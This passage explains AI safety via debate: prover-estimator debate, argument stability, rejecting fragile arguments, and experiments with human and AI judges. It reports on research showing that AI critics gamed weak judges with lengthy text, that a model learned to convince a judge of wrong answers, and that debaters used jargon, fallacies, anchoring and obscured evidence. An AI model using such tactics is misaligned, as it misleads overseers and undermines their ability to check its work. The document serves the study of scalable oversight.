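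Honest arguments grow long partly because experts don't reason in steps that a layperson can check. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may recognise the right approach by instinct, but in a debate she has to justify that instinct or do without it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, that a computation short enough to write out in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

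### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the opponent find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the next round, and in the last round the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

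Alice gains points if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it is wrong in the other. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. Before the last round, his new probabilities are compared with his earlier estimate for the claim they bear on. The stakes grow each round, so if Bob lies early, an honest Alice can win back more than she lost once he contradicts himself or the judge rules against him.

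In a simplified one-round debate over the 100-step argument, Bob knows that exactly one step is false but not which one. He rates the whole argument as false and each step as 99 percent likely to be true, which is consistent. Alice picks a step and says that 99 percent is too low. She gains 0.01 points if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 points if it is false. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though nobody has found the error.

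Now suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same answers. Alice gains 0.01 points whichever step she picks. That is very little, considering that Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works well for honest provers only if their arguments are stable:

Chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one step is wrong

The number ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. It is 100 for the 100-step argument, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can mean that one of them is certainly wrong. If the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 60 of 90 did, ρ is only 4. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so if Bob denies the claim, he must think the 60 studies have, on average, at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong. An honest Alice can then gain at least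 0.25 points from one of them.

### What the proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer all the smaller claims herself. They also proved that for any Alice who always lies, there is a Bob who can keep her average reward close to zero without using much more computation than she does. This second result doesn't require stability, so although an honest Alice can lose the debate when her argument is unstable, an Alice who always lies still earns little against such a Bob.

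The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure for constructing him, because it requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to find out whether ordinary training produces him. The bound on his computing effort also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few claims per round.

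The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about some of them. It also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Barnes objected there that the stability assumption excludes any argument in which every step has to be right, and that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. This is a serious limit, because mathematical proofs and many plans and computer programs have that structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical steps in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the questions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. Barnes also thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used poor tactics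 and could have built more stable arguments from independent evidence.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too fragile, and she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random to debate next. He has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which claim is false.

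The table shows the chance of catching a false conclusion when the argument contains as few errors as possible.

| Argument | Fewest errors that could overturn it | One random check finds an error | Ten random checks find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 studies support the claim | 15 of 60 | 25% | 96% |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% | 20% |
| All 100 steps must be right | 1 of 100 | 1% | 10% |

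This rule is better than a ban on length because it allows a review of 900 studies in which a large majority support one side, but it still bars an honest argument that depends on every step.

Further rounds make errors harder to catch. If each round has a ρ of 4, Bob's chance of catching a lie after three rounds is at least 1 in 64 (4 × 4 × 4). About 190 such debates would give him a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If Alice splits every claim into 99, Bob would have to judge 970,299 final claims to check everything.

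Unlike the earlier protocol, this one has a guarantee for each individual question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement comes from the judge's answers to questions. Better rules alone therefore can't make fragile arguments easy to check in general.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the part of the transcript the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But that result builds on the original model, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the error. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) checks a single prover without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the computation can tolerate a small share of wrong answers or if the answers have a special algebraic structure.

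### When the opponent writes too much

A critic that is meant to expose errors can also overwhelm the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged the results without seeing the correct answers. In early runs, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge preferred long text.

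Limits of up to 150 words on the critiques fixed this. With these limits, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. More importantly, debate stayed accurate for many more training steps, while the model trained without a critic learned to convince the judge of wrong answers and became less accurate. However, the limits sometimes left critics too little space to explain themselves clearly.

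The way debaters present their arguments may also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used added length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to what they hear first. Across the four tactics, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. The longer arguments also contained an additional supporting reason, so judges who favoured them weren't necessarily responding to padding. The study included only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, which may have made the tactics look more effective than they usually are.

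Debate can still help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of groups of people rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers weighted the members' votes. None of the voting methods significantly improved accuracy for groups of weaker AI judges. That is a problem for developers who want to automate the judging. However, Kenton and colleagues got better results with an AI judge by training the debaters.

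### The value of an informed opponent

Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two opposing debaters, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

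A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate between models not trained for it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four games became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

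Ordinary investors have no such opponent when they read an annual report. The people who know where the bad news is usually work for the company, and well-informed analysts have reasons not to share what they know. Litigants have lawyers who look for weaknesses in the other side's case, but after a document dump those lawyers may not know which document to show the judge.

AI developers can make a debate more equal by using the same model on both sides. Irving and colleagues suggested also letting each debater see the other's internal state, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. Similarly, a developer could give a second copy of an agent the full record of the first copy's work and reward it for naming a fault that the first copy's report played down. That might expose a fault the first copy knew about, but not an error that neither copy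 could find.
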